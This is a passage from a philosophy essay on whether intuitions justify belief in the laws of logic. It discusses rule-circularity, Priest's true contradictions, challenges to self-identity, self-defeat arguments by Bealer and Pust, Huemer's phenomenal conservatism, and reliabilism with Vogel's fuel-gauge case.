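"P" and "if P then Q" are both true only in the first row, and "Q" is true there too. This may look like reading the answer off a chart, but Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, sets out the reasoning behind it, which goes like this:

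1. Suppose that "P" is true and that "if P then Q" is true.
2. By the table, if "P" is true and "if P then Q" is true, then "Q" is true.
3. So "Q" is true. **(This is the circular step. It goes from 1 and 2 to the conclusion by modus ponens.)**
4. "P" and "Q" could have been any statements, so modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood.

People sometimes say they know a rule is valid because they can't conceive of an exception. Boghossian thinks they have usually reasoned that there can't be an exception, rather than tried to picture one and failed. For example, we say that we can't conceive of a married bachelor because we have reasoned that a bachelor is an unmarried man and that an unmarried man isn't married.

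This proof is rule-circular. It isn't as bad as an argument that has its conclusion among its premises, which can "prove" anything, but Boghossian's example shows how bad a rule-circular argument can be. His rule lets us infer from any statement that all snow is white. If we assume P, the rule lets us infer that all snow is white. So if P, then all snow is white, whatever P may be, and we have used the rule to justify itself.

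Dogramaci's example is more worrying because it uses a rule that sensible people follow. If 99.999 per cent of Fs are G and something is an F, they conclude that it is G, unless they have a reason to doubt it. The rule isn't valid. Ringo Starr is a person, and 99.999 per cent of people are not Ringo Starr, but it doesn't follow that Ringo Starr isn't Ringo Starr. Someone who hadn't thought of such cases could take an arbitrary F, suppose that 99.999 per cent of Fs are G, conclude by the rule that this F is G, and then generalise to every case. This argument obviously fails, but it has the same structure as the proof of modus ponens.

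Dogramaci blames the last step in both arguments. He thinks that reaching a conclusion about an arbitrary case isn't always enough to justify a conclusion about every case, and that the proof of modus ponens works only for someone already justified in believing the rule valid. He concludes that our knowledge of validity must ultimately not depend on inference, which he sees as a reason to take intuition seriously. But a foundationalist must still explain why the intuition that modus ponens is valid is better than the feeling that a 99.999 per cent rule can't go wrong. Boghossian looks for the difference in the meaning of "if".

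We could also use a truth table to defend the law of non-contradiction. If "P" is true, "not P" is false, and if "P" is false, "not P" is true. The two are never true together, so "P and not P" is always false. But this table has only two rows because whoever drew it assumed that no statement is both true and false.

### Priest's true contradictions

The philosopher Graham Priest thinks the table needs a third row. In *In Contradiction* (1987), he defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. His best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Most philosophers conclude that something has gone wrong, for example because the sentence doesn't make a statement, but Priest concludes that it is both true and false.

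In the third row of Priest's truth table, "P" is both true and false, and so are "not P" and "P and not P". "Not both P and not P" is therefore true in every row, though in the third it is also false. Priest can thus say that every instance of the law of non-contradiction is true, but he denies that this rules out exceptions.

The traditional objection is that a single true contradiction would make everything true. Suppose that P and not P, and let Q be any statement you like, such as "the Moon is made of cheese":

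1. P and not P.
2. So P. (From 1.)
3. So P or Q. (From 2, since "P or Q" is true if either part is.)
4. Not P. (From 1.)
5. So Q. (From 3 and 4.)

Priest rejects step 5, which uses a rule we rely on all the time. If the keys are in the drawer or in the coat, and they aren't in the drawer, they are in the coat. Sextus Empiricus reports that the Stoic Chrysippus credited a hunting dog with this kind of reasoning. The dog reaches a place where three roads meet, sniffs two of them without finding the scent, and runs down the third without sniffing.

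But let P be "This sentence is false" and let Q be "the Moon is made of cheese". If Priest is right that P is both true and false, then "P or Q" is true because P is true, and "not P" is true because P is false. But Q is simply false, so the rule has led from two truths to a falsehood. Priest has no objection to using the rule in the case of the keys, because no claim there is both true and false.

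The derivation therefore doesn't refute him, because anyone who uses step 5 against him assumes that a true "not P" rules out P. But his counterexample won't persuade a traditional logician either, because it works only if a statement can be both true and false.

Step 5 and the law of non-contradiction seem obvious, but so does naive comprehension, the principle that there is a set for every condition. Russell's argument showed that people had to choose between naive comprehension, which seemed obvious about sets, and non-contradiction, which seemed obvious about everything. Priest can keep naive comprehension because he accepts that Russell's set both is and isn't a member of itself, but almost everybody else gave it up. If their only reason was that non-contradiction seemed more obvious, they were relying on the strength of a feeling, and the foundationalist has to show that strong feelings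 of this kind are a guide to truth. Boghossian mentions another principle, Euclid's parallel postulate, that merely seemed self-evident to many people for a very long time.

There are better reasons to side with the majority. In 1942, the logician Haskell Curry published a paradox that uses no negation, so accepting contradictions doesn't resolve it. Let C be the set of all things that meet this condition: if the thing is a member of itself, the Moon is made of cheese. Suppose C is a member of itself. Then it meets the condition, so the Moon is made of cheese. This shows that if C is a member of itself, the Moon is made of cheese. That is the condition for C to belong to itself, so it does, and therefore the Moon is made of cheese.

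To keep naive comprehension, Priest therefore has to restrict the rules for "if" as well as the rule about the keys. Zermelo's weaker principle avoids both paradoxes with ordinary logic, and mathematicians can do almost all their work with it. This seems to me a good reason to prefer the traditional view, but it depends on a judgement about which theory does better overall. A foundationalist who gives this reason for believing the law of non-contradiction no longer treats the belief as basic.

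Lear's point that asserting something rules something out also raises a problem for Priest. If a neighbour says the Earth is flat and Priest replies that it isn't, his reply doesn't by itself rule out that it is also flat. Priest answers that rejecting a claim is different from accepting its negation. He accepts that "This sentence is false" is false without rejecting it, but he rejects the claim that the Earth is flat. If this distinction works, he can disagree with people like anyone else. And if he needs it, even a dialetheist needs some way of ruling things out.

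### Is everything identical to itself?

The law of identity looks safer, but logicians have built systems in which "a = a" isn't always true, some of them to handle names that don't refer to anything. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used the name "Vulcan" for a planet they believed to be closer to the Sun than Mercury. In standard logic, "Vulcan = Vulcan" is a truth of logic, and it implies that something is identical to Vulcan. So we could prove by logic alone that Vulcan exists, although it doesn't. "Free" logics avoid this in several ways. In some, "Vulcan = Vulcan" is false because there is no Vulcan to be identical to anything. In others, it is neither true nor false, or it is true but doesn't imply that Vulcan exists.

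This is a difficulty for the formula, but not for the claim that for any x, x = x. Vulcan doesn't exist, so it isn't among the things that claim is about.

Quantum physics raises a harder question about identity. Two coins placed at random in two boxes have four equally likely arrangements, because either coin could be on the left when each box holds one. For two photons of the same kind, with the boxes as two possible states, there are only three arrangements, which physicists weight equally, because swapping the photons doesn't produce a new one. Erwin Schrödinger concluded that it is meaningless to ask whether a particle observed now is the same one observed earlier. Newton da Costa and Décio Krause later developed logics in which "a = a" isn't a proper sentence when "a" stands for such a particle, so it is neither true nor false.

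Quantum physics doesn't force us to give up the law of identity. We can say that there is no fact about which photon is which after a swap, but that each is still identical to itself. A critic of da Costa and Krause can also ask how there could be two photons if neither is the same as itself or different from the other. They can reply that physicists know how many particles there are without being able to put them in order, as a bank knows how many pounds are in an account without being able to say which pound is which. The comparison is helpful, but it may show that the pounds in an account aren't objects. If photons aren't objects either, the law that every object is identical to itself survives.

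Priest's view leads to a different kind of exception to the law of identity. Two sets differ if one has a member that the other lacks. If Russell's set both is and isn't a member of itself, it has a member that it lacks, and so it differs from itself. It is also identical to itself, since it has exactly the members it has. A defender of identity who wants to rule this out has to appeal to non-contradiction, so the two laws don't give each other independent support.

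It can be hard to say whether someone who denies "a = a" has found an exception or is using "=" in a different sense. When a computer divides zero by zero, it usually stores a special value called "not a number", and a test of whether this value equals itself returns false. Engineers chose this convention deliberately, and nobody thinks they discovered something that isn't itself, because the computer's test for equality isn't a test for identity. A critic may say that da Costa and Krause have also given "=" a new use. But to show that, the critic would have to rely on an account of identity, which would presumably include the claim that everything is identical to itself.

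### What being indispensable supports

Boghossian argues that a thorough scepticism about logic undermines itself. Suppose a sceptic shows that nobody could be justified in believing that modus ponens is valid. It seems to follow that nobody is entitled to reason by it. But the sceptic reached this conclusion by deduction, so if it is true, the sceptic isn't justified in believing it. Boghossian makes a similar point about Quine's proposal that experience could lead us to revise logic, since we would need logic to work out which revision fitted experience best.

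This helps the foundationalist, because it means her critics can't reasonably ask her to stop using logic until she has justified it. It also makes her position less arbitrary than the "Wednesday Foundationalist's", since we can easily do without a rule about Wednesdays.

But it doesn't give her a reason to think the laws are true. Frege considered the suggestion that we have to accept the law of identity unless we want to throw our thought into confusion and give up judging altogether. He said he would neither dispute nor support this, but that it would only be a reason for our *taking* the law to be true, not for its *being* true. If evolution had given all humans the same ineradicable mistake about logic, they would find that indispensable too, and anyone who tried to argue against it would use it in their arguments.

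Some philosophers suggest that a belief is reasonable without support if every justification a person has presupposes it. Boghossian also says that which beliefs are indispensable in this way might vary from one thinker to another. He imagines someone who takes the denial of the law of non-contradiction as basic, and on this suggestion that person's belief would be reasonable too. A foundationalist might reply that nobody could think that way. That seems plausible if the person denies the law about everything, as Aristotle's opponent does, but Priest claims only that the law has some exceptions, and he writes books that other people understand.

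So the principles we can't do without seem to be weaker than the laws themselves. Saying anything requires ruling something out, and reasoning requires drawing some conclusions without first adding the rules of inference to our premises. Neither requirement settles whether there are a few true contradictions, or whether a photon is identical to itself. Even where a law is indispensable, a foundationalist who wants to call her intuition of it rational still has to explain why beliefs we can't avoid are likely to be true. Crispin Wright thinks we may rely on the basic laws of logic, but he doesn't think we can know that they hold.

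## Defending intuition by intuition

A rationalist can defend intuition more directly than by arguing that we can't do without the laws of logic. If asked why she believes that nothing is both so and not so, she can say she sees that it must be true. If asked why seeing this is a reason to believe it, she can say she also sees that it is a reason. Some rationalists accept that any defence of intuition will rely on intuition somewhere, and think this leaves them no worse off than people who defend eyesight or memory.

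### BonJour's answer to his own demand

In 1978 and 1985, BonJour demanded a metajustification for every supposedly basic empirical belief. In chapter 5 of *In Defense of Pure Reason*, he considers the same demand for rational insight. He opens the chapter by asking whether insight can give a compelling reason to think a belief true. He doesn't think anyone could produce a separate argument that it does. In a passage that Morlock quotes from the previous chapter, he says that an a priori argument for rationalism would beg the question. An argument from observations wouldn't help, because it would need a priori principles to reach its conclusion.

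BonJour concludes that the demand itself is mistaken. Someone who asks for a further reason to trust an insight, he argues, has already assumed that the insight isn't a reason on its own, and rationalists deny exactly that. The demand treats a person who sees that nothing can be wholly red and wholly green as if she reasoned like this:

1. It strikes me that nothing can be wholly red and wholly green.
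2. What strikes me in this way is usually true.
3. So probably nothing can be wholly red and wholly green.

If she did reason like this, she would need support for line 2, just as a driver who sees the oil light come on can't conclude anything from it unless she has reason to think the light works. But on BonJour's view, she is thinking about red and green rather than reading a signal. Her reason is what she grasps about the colors, and she needn't think about herself to have it.

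This explains why BonJour could make the demand of perception but not of insight, a difference Plantinga suspected was arbitrary. Looking at a cup doesn't show anyone why there has to be a cup there, whereas an insight at least purports to show why its content must be true. BonJour has since treated perception less harshly, and Information Philosopher describes his later view as a "Cartesian foundationalism".

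The reply works against a critic who thinks that no intuition can justify a belief until the believer has justified a principle about intuitions. But BonJour also lets *apparent* insights justify beliefs, which makes the reply less convincing. A logician who considered naive comprehension in 1895 wasn't thinking about herself either, but the principle is false, so she couldn't have grasped its truth. If she was justified, her reason must have been that she *seemed* to grasp it, and then line 2 looks relevant after all.

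A fortune-teller could give the same reply, that anybody who wants a reason to trust her crystal ball has already assumed that its pictures aren't reasons. BonJour can answer that the ball shows rain in Lisbon without showing why it has to rain there. The difference is real, but to explain why it matters, he has to appeal to examples like red and green and ask whether we find it obvious that we have a good reason in these cases.

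BonJour admits this, saying that the case for rationalism must rest on "intuitive and dialectical considerations". The main dialectical one is that the alternative seems to be scepticism. Observation justifies beliefs about what we are observing now, but most of our beliefs are about the past, the future or things out of sight. Those beliefs depend on inferences that go beyond anything observed, and BonJour says that observation can't justify such inferences. So either we have a priori justification for them or most of our beliefs are unjustified.

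Morlock objects that this argument was supposed to support the appeal to examples but itself depends on one, since only an example such as logic would persuade anyone that observation can't justify the step. The argument would also show at most that some justification is a priori, not that it comes from rational insight. Tim Crane, reviewing *In Defense of Pure Reason*, similarly complains that the appeal to insight "seems to give out a little too soon". He thinks BonJour shows that insight needn't be mysterious, but wants to hear more about how it works and which necessary truths it covers.

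### Bealer's self-defeat argument

Bealer agrees that we could defend intuition by citing our intuitions about what counts as evidence. He thinks this defence is correct but doesn't expect it to convince a sceptic, so he also tries to show that those who reject intuition refute themselves by their own standards.

In *A Theory of the A Priori*, his opponents are followers of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who hoped to do without a priori knowledge. Bealer attributes three principles to them:

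- **Empiricism:** a person's evidence consists of their experiences and observations.
- **Holism:** people are justified in accepting a theory exactly when it is the simplest overall explanation of all or most of their evidence, or a part of that explanation.
- **Naturalism:** natural science, together with the logic and mathematics it needs, is the simplest overall explanation of all or most of anyone's experiences and observations.

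These principles imply that a theory is justified only if it is part of natural science, including its logic and mathematics. Quineans use this result against claims that some truths are necessary or that two expressions have the same meaning. They argue that science in its simplest form doesn't need such claims, so nobody is justified in believing them.

Bealer then asks whether the three principles are part of natural science. They contain the words "justified", "evidence", "explain", "theory" and "simplest". These words, like "necessary", are not among the basic terms of science in its simplest form. Scientists could still use these words if they could define them in terms of physics or chemistry. But saying that one expression defines another is making a claim about meaning, and the Quineans have just excluded such claims. So the principles aren't part of natural science, and by their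 own standard nobody is justified in believing them.

Bealer finds holism and naturalism plausible, so he rejects the first principle and replaces it with one on which a person's basic evidence consists of both experiences and intuitions. Our intuitions about justification and explanation can then support all three principles, including the new one.

A Quinean might invent a scientific term, J, that applies to exactly the theories he wants to call justified, and try to derive a principle about J from science. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), a teaching handout, explains Bealer's answer, which is that nobody has a reason to care which theories are J unless being J amounts to being justified. The Quinean can't state within his science that it does. If he adds that statement, his theory is no longer the simplest one that explains his experiences.

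But this works only against empiricists who share Quine's doubts about meaning, as the handout points out. Casullo agrees in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, and adds that many empiricists leave it to the sciences to settle which concepts of meaning they need. If linguists find that they need the idea of two expressions having the same meaning, scientific theories can include definitions, and an empiricist can try to define "justified".

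Bealer has a broader argument for such opponents. Before empiricists can formulate a theory of knowledge, they have to decide what counts as an observation or an explanation, and they seem to do this by intuition. If these intuitions are unreliable, the theories built on them will be too. If they are reliable, Bealer thinks our intuitions about evidence should also be reliable, and many of those imply that intuitions are evidence.

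Casullo replies that many empiricists don't have intuitions of this last kind. Intuition seems mysterious to them. He also thinks that an empiricist can use intuitions freely as long as they ultimately come from experience, like our sense that a house will fall if someone undermines its foundations. That seems right, so this argument can't settle whether any justification is a priori. It may still make it hard to reject intuitions altogether.

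Some Quineans would avoid the dispute. Crane says that BonJour misses the point when he accuses Quine of begging the question, because Quine wasn't trying to prove a thesis about justification from premises his opponents accept. Quine wanted philosophers to stop thinking in terms of "a priori" and "justified" because they hadn't learned much by doing so. Someone who proposes this doesn't claim to be justified in Bealer's sense. But he can't claim that intuitions fail to justify beliefs either, so he isn't disagreeing with a foundationalist who says they do.

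### Pust's rule for sceptics

Joel Pust uses the same strategy against a different sceptical argument, which began with Gilbert Harman's writing on ethics in 1977. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by, we probably have to mention a proton to explain why she thinks so. But if you see some children setting fire to a cat and think that what they are doing is wrong, Harman says we can explain your thought by mentioning only your moral outlook and how you came to have it, without supposing that the act really is wrong.

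Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, finds a general principle behind this. The principle is that people are justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of why they make the judgements they do, apart from beliefs about those judgements themselves. He points out that Alvin Goldman made a similar argument about metaphysics, and that we could extend it to any part of philosophy.

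Harman's principle also threatens logic. A psychologist might explain why the law of non-contradiction seems true to us by describing how children's brains develop, without saying that the law is true. If the principle is correct and this explanation is complete, the intuition is merely psychological.

Pust considers two ways to support the principle. One is to say that it is obvious, but he doesn't find it obvious, especially once he sees what it rules out. The other is to generalise from cases in which we can tell whether a belief is justified, but the principle seems to exclude the belief that two and two are four, which is as clear a case of a justified belief as any. Both methods also use the contents of intuitions as evidence, which the principle forbids.

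The principle also fails its own test. It is a claim about justification, and its truth doesn't seem to help explain why anybody judges anything. So if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it. A defender could reply that it does help explain some of our judgements, but then a moralist could say the same about the wrongness of burning cats.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pust turns this into a rule for anyone who argues that we shouldn't trust intuitions of some kind. The premises mustn't depend on intuitions of that kind for support, and there mustn't be good reason to think that the premises fail their own standard. Pust grants that an argument can break this rule and still be sound, but says it can't give a thoughtful person a justified belief in its conclusion.

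The circularity argument may seem to break this rule. Its third premise, that a foundationalist's mark is arbitrary if nothing justifies it, is a claim about justification, and critics presumably accept it because it seems right. This would be a serious problem if they concluded that no intuition justifies anything. But they conclude only that foundationalists can't justify their mark without circularity, and they can consistently accept this while relying on some intuitions. They can't, however, claim to have a non-circular mark that picks out the intuitions behind the third premise.

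### What self-defeat leaves open

Even if a sceptic refutes himself, it doesn't follow that intuitions justify beliefs. Someone who argues that no belief is justified can't be justified in accepting his own conclusion, but the conclusion might still be true. Pust concedes that his argument doesn't show that Harman's principle is false, but he thinks it gives rationalists part of a positive case, because intuitions seem necessary for anyone who wants a justified view about justification.

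The argument that no one can justifiably believe intuitions are worthless doesn't work against sceptics who don't want such a justification. Sextus Empiricus admitted that sceptical arguments cancel themselves along with everything else, and compared them to purgative drugs, which leave the body together with what they drive out. He was content to suspend judgement about both sides, so he didn't hold the belief that the argument says he can't justify.

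A sceptic could also borrow the rationalist's trust in intuition and try to derive something absurd from it. Pust sets out an argument of this kind, which comes to this:

1. Suppose that we are justified in believing whatever is intuitive.
2. Harman's principle is intuitive.
3. So we are justified in believing Harman's principle.
4. If Harman's principle is true, being intuitive doesn't justify a belief.
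5. So we are justified in believing that being intuitive doesn't justify a belief.
6. If we are justified in believing that some kind of support doesn't justify a belief, support of that kind doesn't justify our beliefs.
7. So if being intuitive justifies our beliefs, it doesn't justify them.

The sceptic doesn't have to believe any of this. It is enough that the rationalist does.

Pust replies that line 2 is false. He adds that even if the principle were somewhat intuitive, rationalists think intuitions give only defeasible support, and many stronger intuitions count against it. These replies seem right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, he also objects that the sceptic needs some justification for the rules of inference in the argument. This objection is less convincing, since the rationalist accepts those rules and the sceptic can borrow them.

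The argument would be more worrying if it used a principle that rationalists really do find obvious. One candidate is that no source can establish its own reliability, which most people accept when they think about liars or crystal balls. If intuitions justify beliefs, they justify this principle, which implies that nobody can use intuition to show that intuition is reliable. But this is no reason to deny that intuition *is* reliable, just as a man may be honest even though he can't prove it by vouching for himself.

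Another difficulty with self-defeat is that it can leave both sides without justification. Imagine a man who wakes to find an empty packet of pills by his bed. According to the leaflet, they will make his reasoning unreliable for the next day, though it will feel normal. He concludes that he can't trust his reasoning. But he reached this conclusion by reasoning, so if it is true, he shouldn't trust the way he reached it. It would still be foolish of him to dismiss the conclusion as self-defeating and rely on his reasoning to do his tax return.

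Silva (2015), in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, considers a critic who has good reason to think that intuition is unreliable and argues that it therefore can't justify beliefs. Pust may be right that the critic needs intuition to support the principle that only reliable sources justify beliefs, in which case the critic isn't justified in accepting the conclusion. But as long as there is undefeated reason to think that intuition is unreliable, rationalists aren't justified in trusting it either. Silva concludes that they have to "get their hands dirty" and answer the evidence of unreliability.

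This evidence is limited in the case of logic. Pust notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia that most of a person's intuitions don't conflict with each other. When some do, as in Russell's paradox, we can often keep the more obvious ones, and at worst suspend judgement about those in conflict. Nobody has anything like the leaflet for the intuition that everything is identical to itself. But a rationalist who gives this reply is no longer relying on the self-defeat argument.

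### A source that endorses itself

Pust does offer one positive reason for treating intuition differently from other sources. He says that only intuition clearly produces conscious states, distinct from belief, whose contents are about justification. For example, it can seem to a person that when something seems obviously true, she has a reason to believe it. Eyesight can show that there is a cup on the table, but it can't show that people are justified in believing what they see. Pust also thinks that no memory experience is about whether memory justifies beliefs. So if any source can support itself, intuition can.

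Suppose a guru's followers believe everything he says. He tells them that onions cloud the mind, that the Moon is hollow, and that they are right to believe whatever he tells them. This last claim is about justification, so the guru's word supports itself too.

Pust's wording seems to exclude this case. The followers hear the guru say that they are right to believe him, but hearing it doesn't make it seem true to them. They need some reason to trust him before they can conclude that it is true, whereas a person who has an intuition doesn't rely on testimony.

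But suppose instead that the guru teaches his followers to meditate, and during meditation things begin to strike them as true without any inference. It strikes them that the Moon is hollow. It also strikes them that whatever strikes a person in meditation is reasonable to believe, and they can't see how this could be otherwise. They now have conscious states, distinct from beliefs, whose contents are about justification. If these count as intuitions, they support meditation in the same way that Pust's intuitions support intuition. If they don't, then intuition isn't the only source that can support itself.

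A rationalist will say that we can check the followers' claims. Seismometers that Apollo astronauts left on the Moon recorded waves travelling through its interior, so it isn't hollow. Bealer tests any supposed source of evidence by asking whether one person's results are consistent, whether other people's results agree with them, and whether other sources confirm them. He thinks intuition does well on all three tests. But according to the handout on his view, intuition passes the last test mainly because it and observation are seldom about the same things. A more cautious guru could pass it equally well by avoiding the Moon and speaking only about justification, infinite sets and the nature of goodness.

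The handout also describes a rule on which only visual experiences count as evidence, and a man called Bob is justified too. The theory that results from following this rule supports both the rule and the claim that Bob is justified. So a source's support for itself doesn't distinguish good sources from bad ones. It does count for a little, since rationalists would have been in serious trouble if intuitions had seemed worthless to nearly everybody.

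Like Alston, Pust argues that a ban on epistemic circularity would count against eyesight and memory too. He says that if we allow circularity for them, critics haven't explained why we shouldn't allow it for intuition. This is a good reply to someone who trusts their eyes and rejects intuition only because its defence is circular. But the guru's followers can say the same thing, so it doesn't help against them.

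In *Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition*, Michael Bergmann similarly relies on intuitions about what justifies what to answer sceptics about perception, memory and reasoning. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book for showing that a gap between evidence and truth affects all our basic faculties, including a priori intuition. But the reviewer thinks that appealing to intuition makes the usual worries about common-sense replies to scepticism worse. This is understandable, since a person who already doubts their eyes is being asked to trust another faculty with the same kind of gap.

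### Trusting whatever seems true

Michael Huemer's "phenomenal conservatism" doesn't require intuitions to have a special mark to justify beliefs. It holds that if something seems true to a person, that gives them at least some justification for believing it, unless they have a defeater. This applies to intuitions, perceptions and memories alike. The view therefore denies the first premise of the circularity argument, that some intuitions give no justification. This removes the reason for the second premise, that foundationalists need a principle to pick out the intuitions that do.

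On this view, the law of non-contradiction is a basic belief for anyone to whom it seems true, including people who have never heard of epistemology. It was also reasonable to believe naive comprehension before 1901. Both verdicts seem right. It is harder to accept that the gambler has *some* justification for expecting red, but Huemer's principle doesn't imply that he has enough to make betting sensible.

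Huemer's main argument for the principle is another self-defeat argument. As Silva summarises it, people who reject the principle do so because of how things seem to them, so their view can't be both true and justified. This works against someone who says that no seeming ever justifies a belief. But a critic might say that seemings justify beliefs unless they come from wishes, and this view isn't self-defeating if it rests on seemings that don't come from wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the only support for views like Huemer's is that they fit our intuitions about when people are justified. So these views can't provide an independent defence of intuition.

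Wishful thinking raises a harder problem. In an example from the philosopher Peter Markie, two people panning for gold notice a yellowish pebble that is in fact a nugget. It seems to be gold to the expert because she has learned to recognise gold, and to the beginner because he badly wants to find some. If seeming to be gold is enough, both have a justification for believing that it is gold, even though the beginner's wish has nothing to do with what the pebble is made of.

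A defender of Huemer can point out that the expert has further evidence, such as her memory of being right before. They can also say that the beginner isn't to blame if he doesn't know his wish is affecting him. The pebble looks like gold to him, and it would be odd for him to believe that it isn't.

But in similar cases there may be no further evidence. Suppose a mathematics student has spent three years on a theorem that depends on one small assumption. She needs the assumption to be true so badly that it has come to seem obvious to her. It also seems obvious to her examiner, but only because he understands it. Neither has a proof. On Huemer's principle, if it seems equally obvious to both of them, these seemings give them equal justification. A foundationalist who wants to call the examiner's intuition rational and the student's merely psychological can't base the difference on how the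 assumption seems to them.

Huemer can say that the difference will appear when the student discovers that her wish produced her intuition, since this discovery is a defeater. But it defeats her justification only if she also has reason to think that seemings produced by wishes are often false. That is a principle for telling good intuitions from bad ones, and we can ask what justifies it. Perhaps it seems obvious to her, or perhaps she has counted how often her hopes misled her, relying on other seemings to do so. Some people believe that wanting something very much is a sign that it will come true. If this seems right to the student, and nothing else she believes counts against it, learning where her intuition came from won't take her justification away.

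So defeaters bring back the question of which intuitions to trust, but only when people find a reason for doubt. This is an improvement, because until then they can reasonably believe the laws of logic without answering it. But people to whom different things seem true will find different reasons for doubt. Russell's contradiction was a defeater for most logicians who believed naive comprehension, but it isn't one for Graham Priest if it seems to him that some contradictions are true. On Huemer's view, he may then be justified in believing that there is a set for every condition, while other logicians are justified in denying it.

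## Reliabilism: what counts is whether the source gets things right

On Huemer's view, a student who badly wants an assumption to be true and an examiner who understands it can be equally justified in believing it, because it seems equally obvious to both. Reliabilists look instead at how each came to believe it. Understanding an assumption usually leads people to the truth about it, and wanting it to be true doesn't. So the examiner's belief is justified and the student's isn't, even if neither knows why the assumption seems obvious.

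A foundationalist can apply this to all intuitions by saying that an intuition justifies a belief if its source is reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. She then denies premise 3 of the circularity argument, because a fact about the source, rather than any justification she has for a principle, keeps her choice of mark from being arbitrary.

### Goldman's proposal

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the view its standard form in a 1979 paper called "What Is Justified Belief?". He compared ways of forming beliefs that plainly don't justify them, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with others that plainly do, such as seeing, remembering and reasoning well. The first lead to error a good deal of the time, and the second mostly lead to true beliefs. Goldman proposed that this explains the difference in justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia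 of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out his two main principles, which come to this:

- A belief that doesn't depend on other beliefs is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs.
- A belief that does depend on other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to truths when it starts from truths.

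Someone who misreads the prices on a restaurant bill can add them correctly and still get the wrong total.

Inferred beliefs get their justification from earlier ones, so the series has to start with beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs. Reliabilism is therefore a kind of foundationalism. The regress stops at a process that mostly produces true beliefs, and the believer needn't have any view about that process. Goldman left "mostly" vague. It has to mean well over half the time but needn't mean always, so a justified belief can be false.

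The gambler who is sure that red is next does badly by this standard, since he is wrong more than half the time. But if people's intuitions about the simplest laws of logic are mostly true, anyone who finds it obvious that nothing is both so and not so is justified in believing it, even if she has never heard of reliability.

Goldman also allowed for defeaters. Suppose Alice is looking at a red vase, and a friend tells her, wrongly, that it is a white vase under a red light. It no longer seems reasonable for her to believe that the vase is red, although her eyes are as good as before. Goldman's rule was roughly that a belief isn't justified if the person has another reliable process available, such as trusting a friend, that would make her give the belief up. Russell's refutation of naive comprehension takes four lines, and a good logician in 1895 could have worked it out. Oddly, if that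 reasoning counts as available to her, she was never justified in believing naive comprehension, although nobody had yet thought of the refutation.

### Being justified and showing it

Alston agrees that a way of forming beliefs must be reliable if it is to justify them, but he doesn't think reliability is always enough. He distinguishes being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. You may have good reason to think a colleague is angry, from the way he looks and talks, without being able to say what about his look or voice gives you that reason. You are justified in your belief, but if he denied being angry, you would have trouble justifying it to him.

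Alston thinks the same is true one level up. The belief that you are justified in thinking your colleague is angry is a further belief, and you can be justified in holding it without having shown that you are. Critics confuse these levels if they argue that a person isn't justified in believing the law of non-contradiction because she can't show that she is. Alston compares showing that a belief is justified to tying something down with a rope. We can do it for any one belief, but then the rope itself needs to be tied down.

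A track record can still be useful to someone who trusts a source in practice but can't see why she should. Alston thinks Descartes was in this position in the *Meditations*. He kept relying on his senses while he wondered whether that was rational, and he could have used a record of their successes to reassure himself.

But the fortune-teller has such a record too. That record can justify her trust in her crystal ball only if the ball is in fact reliable, and Alston admitted that telling people this offers them "a stone instead of bread".

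### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel used a similar case in 2000 to argue that reliabilism is false. Roxanne believes whatever the fuel gauge in her car reads. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes the case, she has no justification for thinking that the gauge is reliable, and none for thinking that it isn't. In fact it is. Each day she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
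2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right today.

After many days Roxanne concludes that the gauge is reliable. It looks as if reliabilists have to accept her conclusion. She is justified in believing 1 because her eyesight is reliable, and 2 because the gauge is reliable. Line 3 follows from them, and generalising from many instances is usually a good way to reason. Yet she has done nothing to find out whether the gauge works. Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the same complaint about our natural faculties: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!"

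The problem is easier to see if the gauge is faulty. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that ordinary drivers have other checks, since the needle drops on a long drive and rises when they fill the tank. So suppose that Roxanne's brother does all the driving, and that she only looks at the dashboard each morning. Suppose too that the needle sometimes sticks at the previous day's reading:

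| Day | Gauge reads | Tank really is | Is the gauge right? | Roxanne's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | yes | right |
| 2 | ¾ | ¾ | yes | right |
| 3 | ¾ | ½ | no | right |
| 4 | ½ | ½ | yes | right |
| 5 | ½ | ¼ | no | right |
| 6 | full | full | yes | right |
| 7 | full | ¾ | no | right |
| 8 | ¾ | ¾ | yes | right |
| 9 | ½ | ½ | yes | right |
| 10 | ½ | ¼ | no | right |
| **Score** | | | **6 out of 10** | **10 out of 10** |

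Roxanne judges the gauge perfectly accurate because she compares each reading with a belief she got from it. She would judge a gauge that was never right the same way. Reliabilists can say that she isn't justified with the bad gauge, because it is unreliable. But with a working gauge, she would do exactly the same things and write the same ten verdicts in her notebook.

One reply is that Roxanne has carried out what some philosophers call a "no-lose investigation", one that could never have counted against the gauge. A reliabilist could add a rule against such investigations and still allow some uses of intuition to test intuition. A logician who concludes that naive comprehension is true because it still seems true is doing what Roxanne does. Russell instead tested it by drawing out its consequences, and it failed. It is less clear that the law of non-contradiction can be tested this way,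 since it is hard to see what result logicians would count against it.

Bondy thinks reliabilists don't have to approve of Roxanne's reasoning, because checking a source against itself is an unreliable way to form beliefs. Suppose people check ten sources this way, including crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings, and only four are reliable. All ten will pass, so people who conclude that a source is reliable because it passed will be right four times out of ten. By the reliabilist's own standard, their conclusion isn't justified, even when the source is a good fuel gauge.

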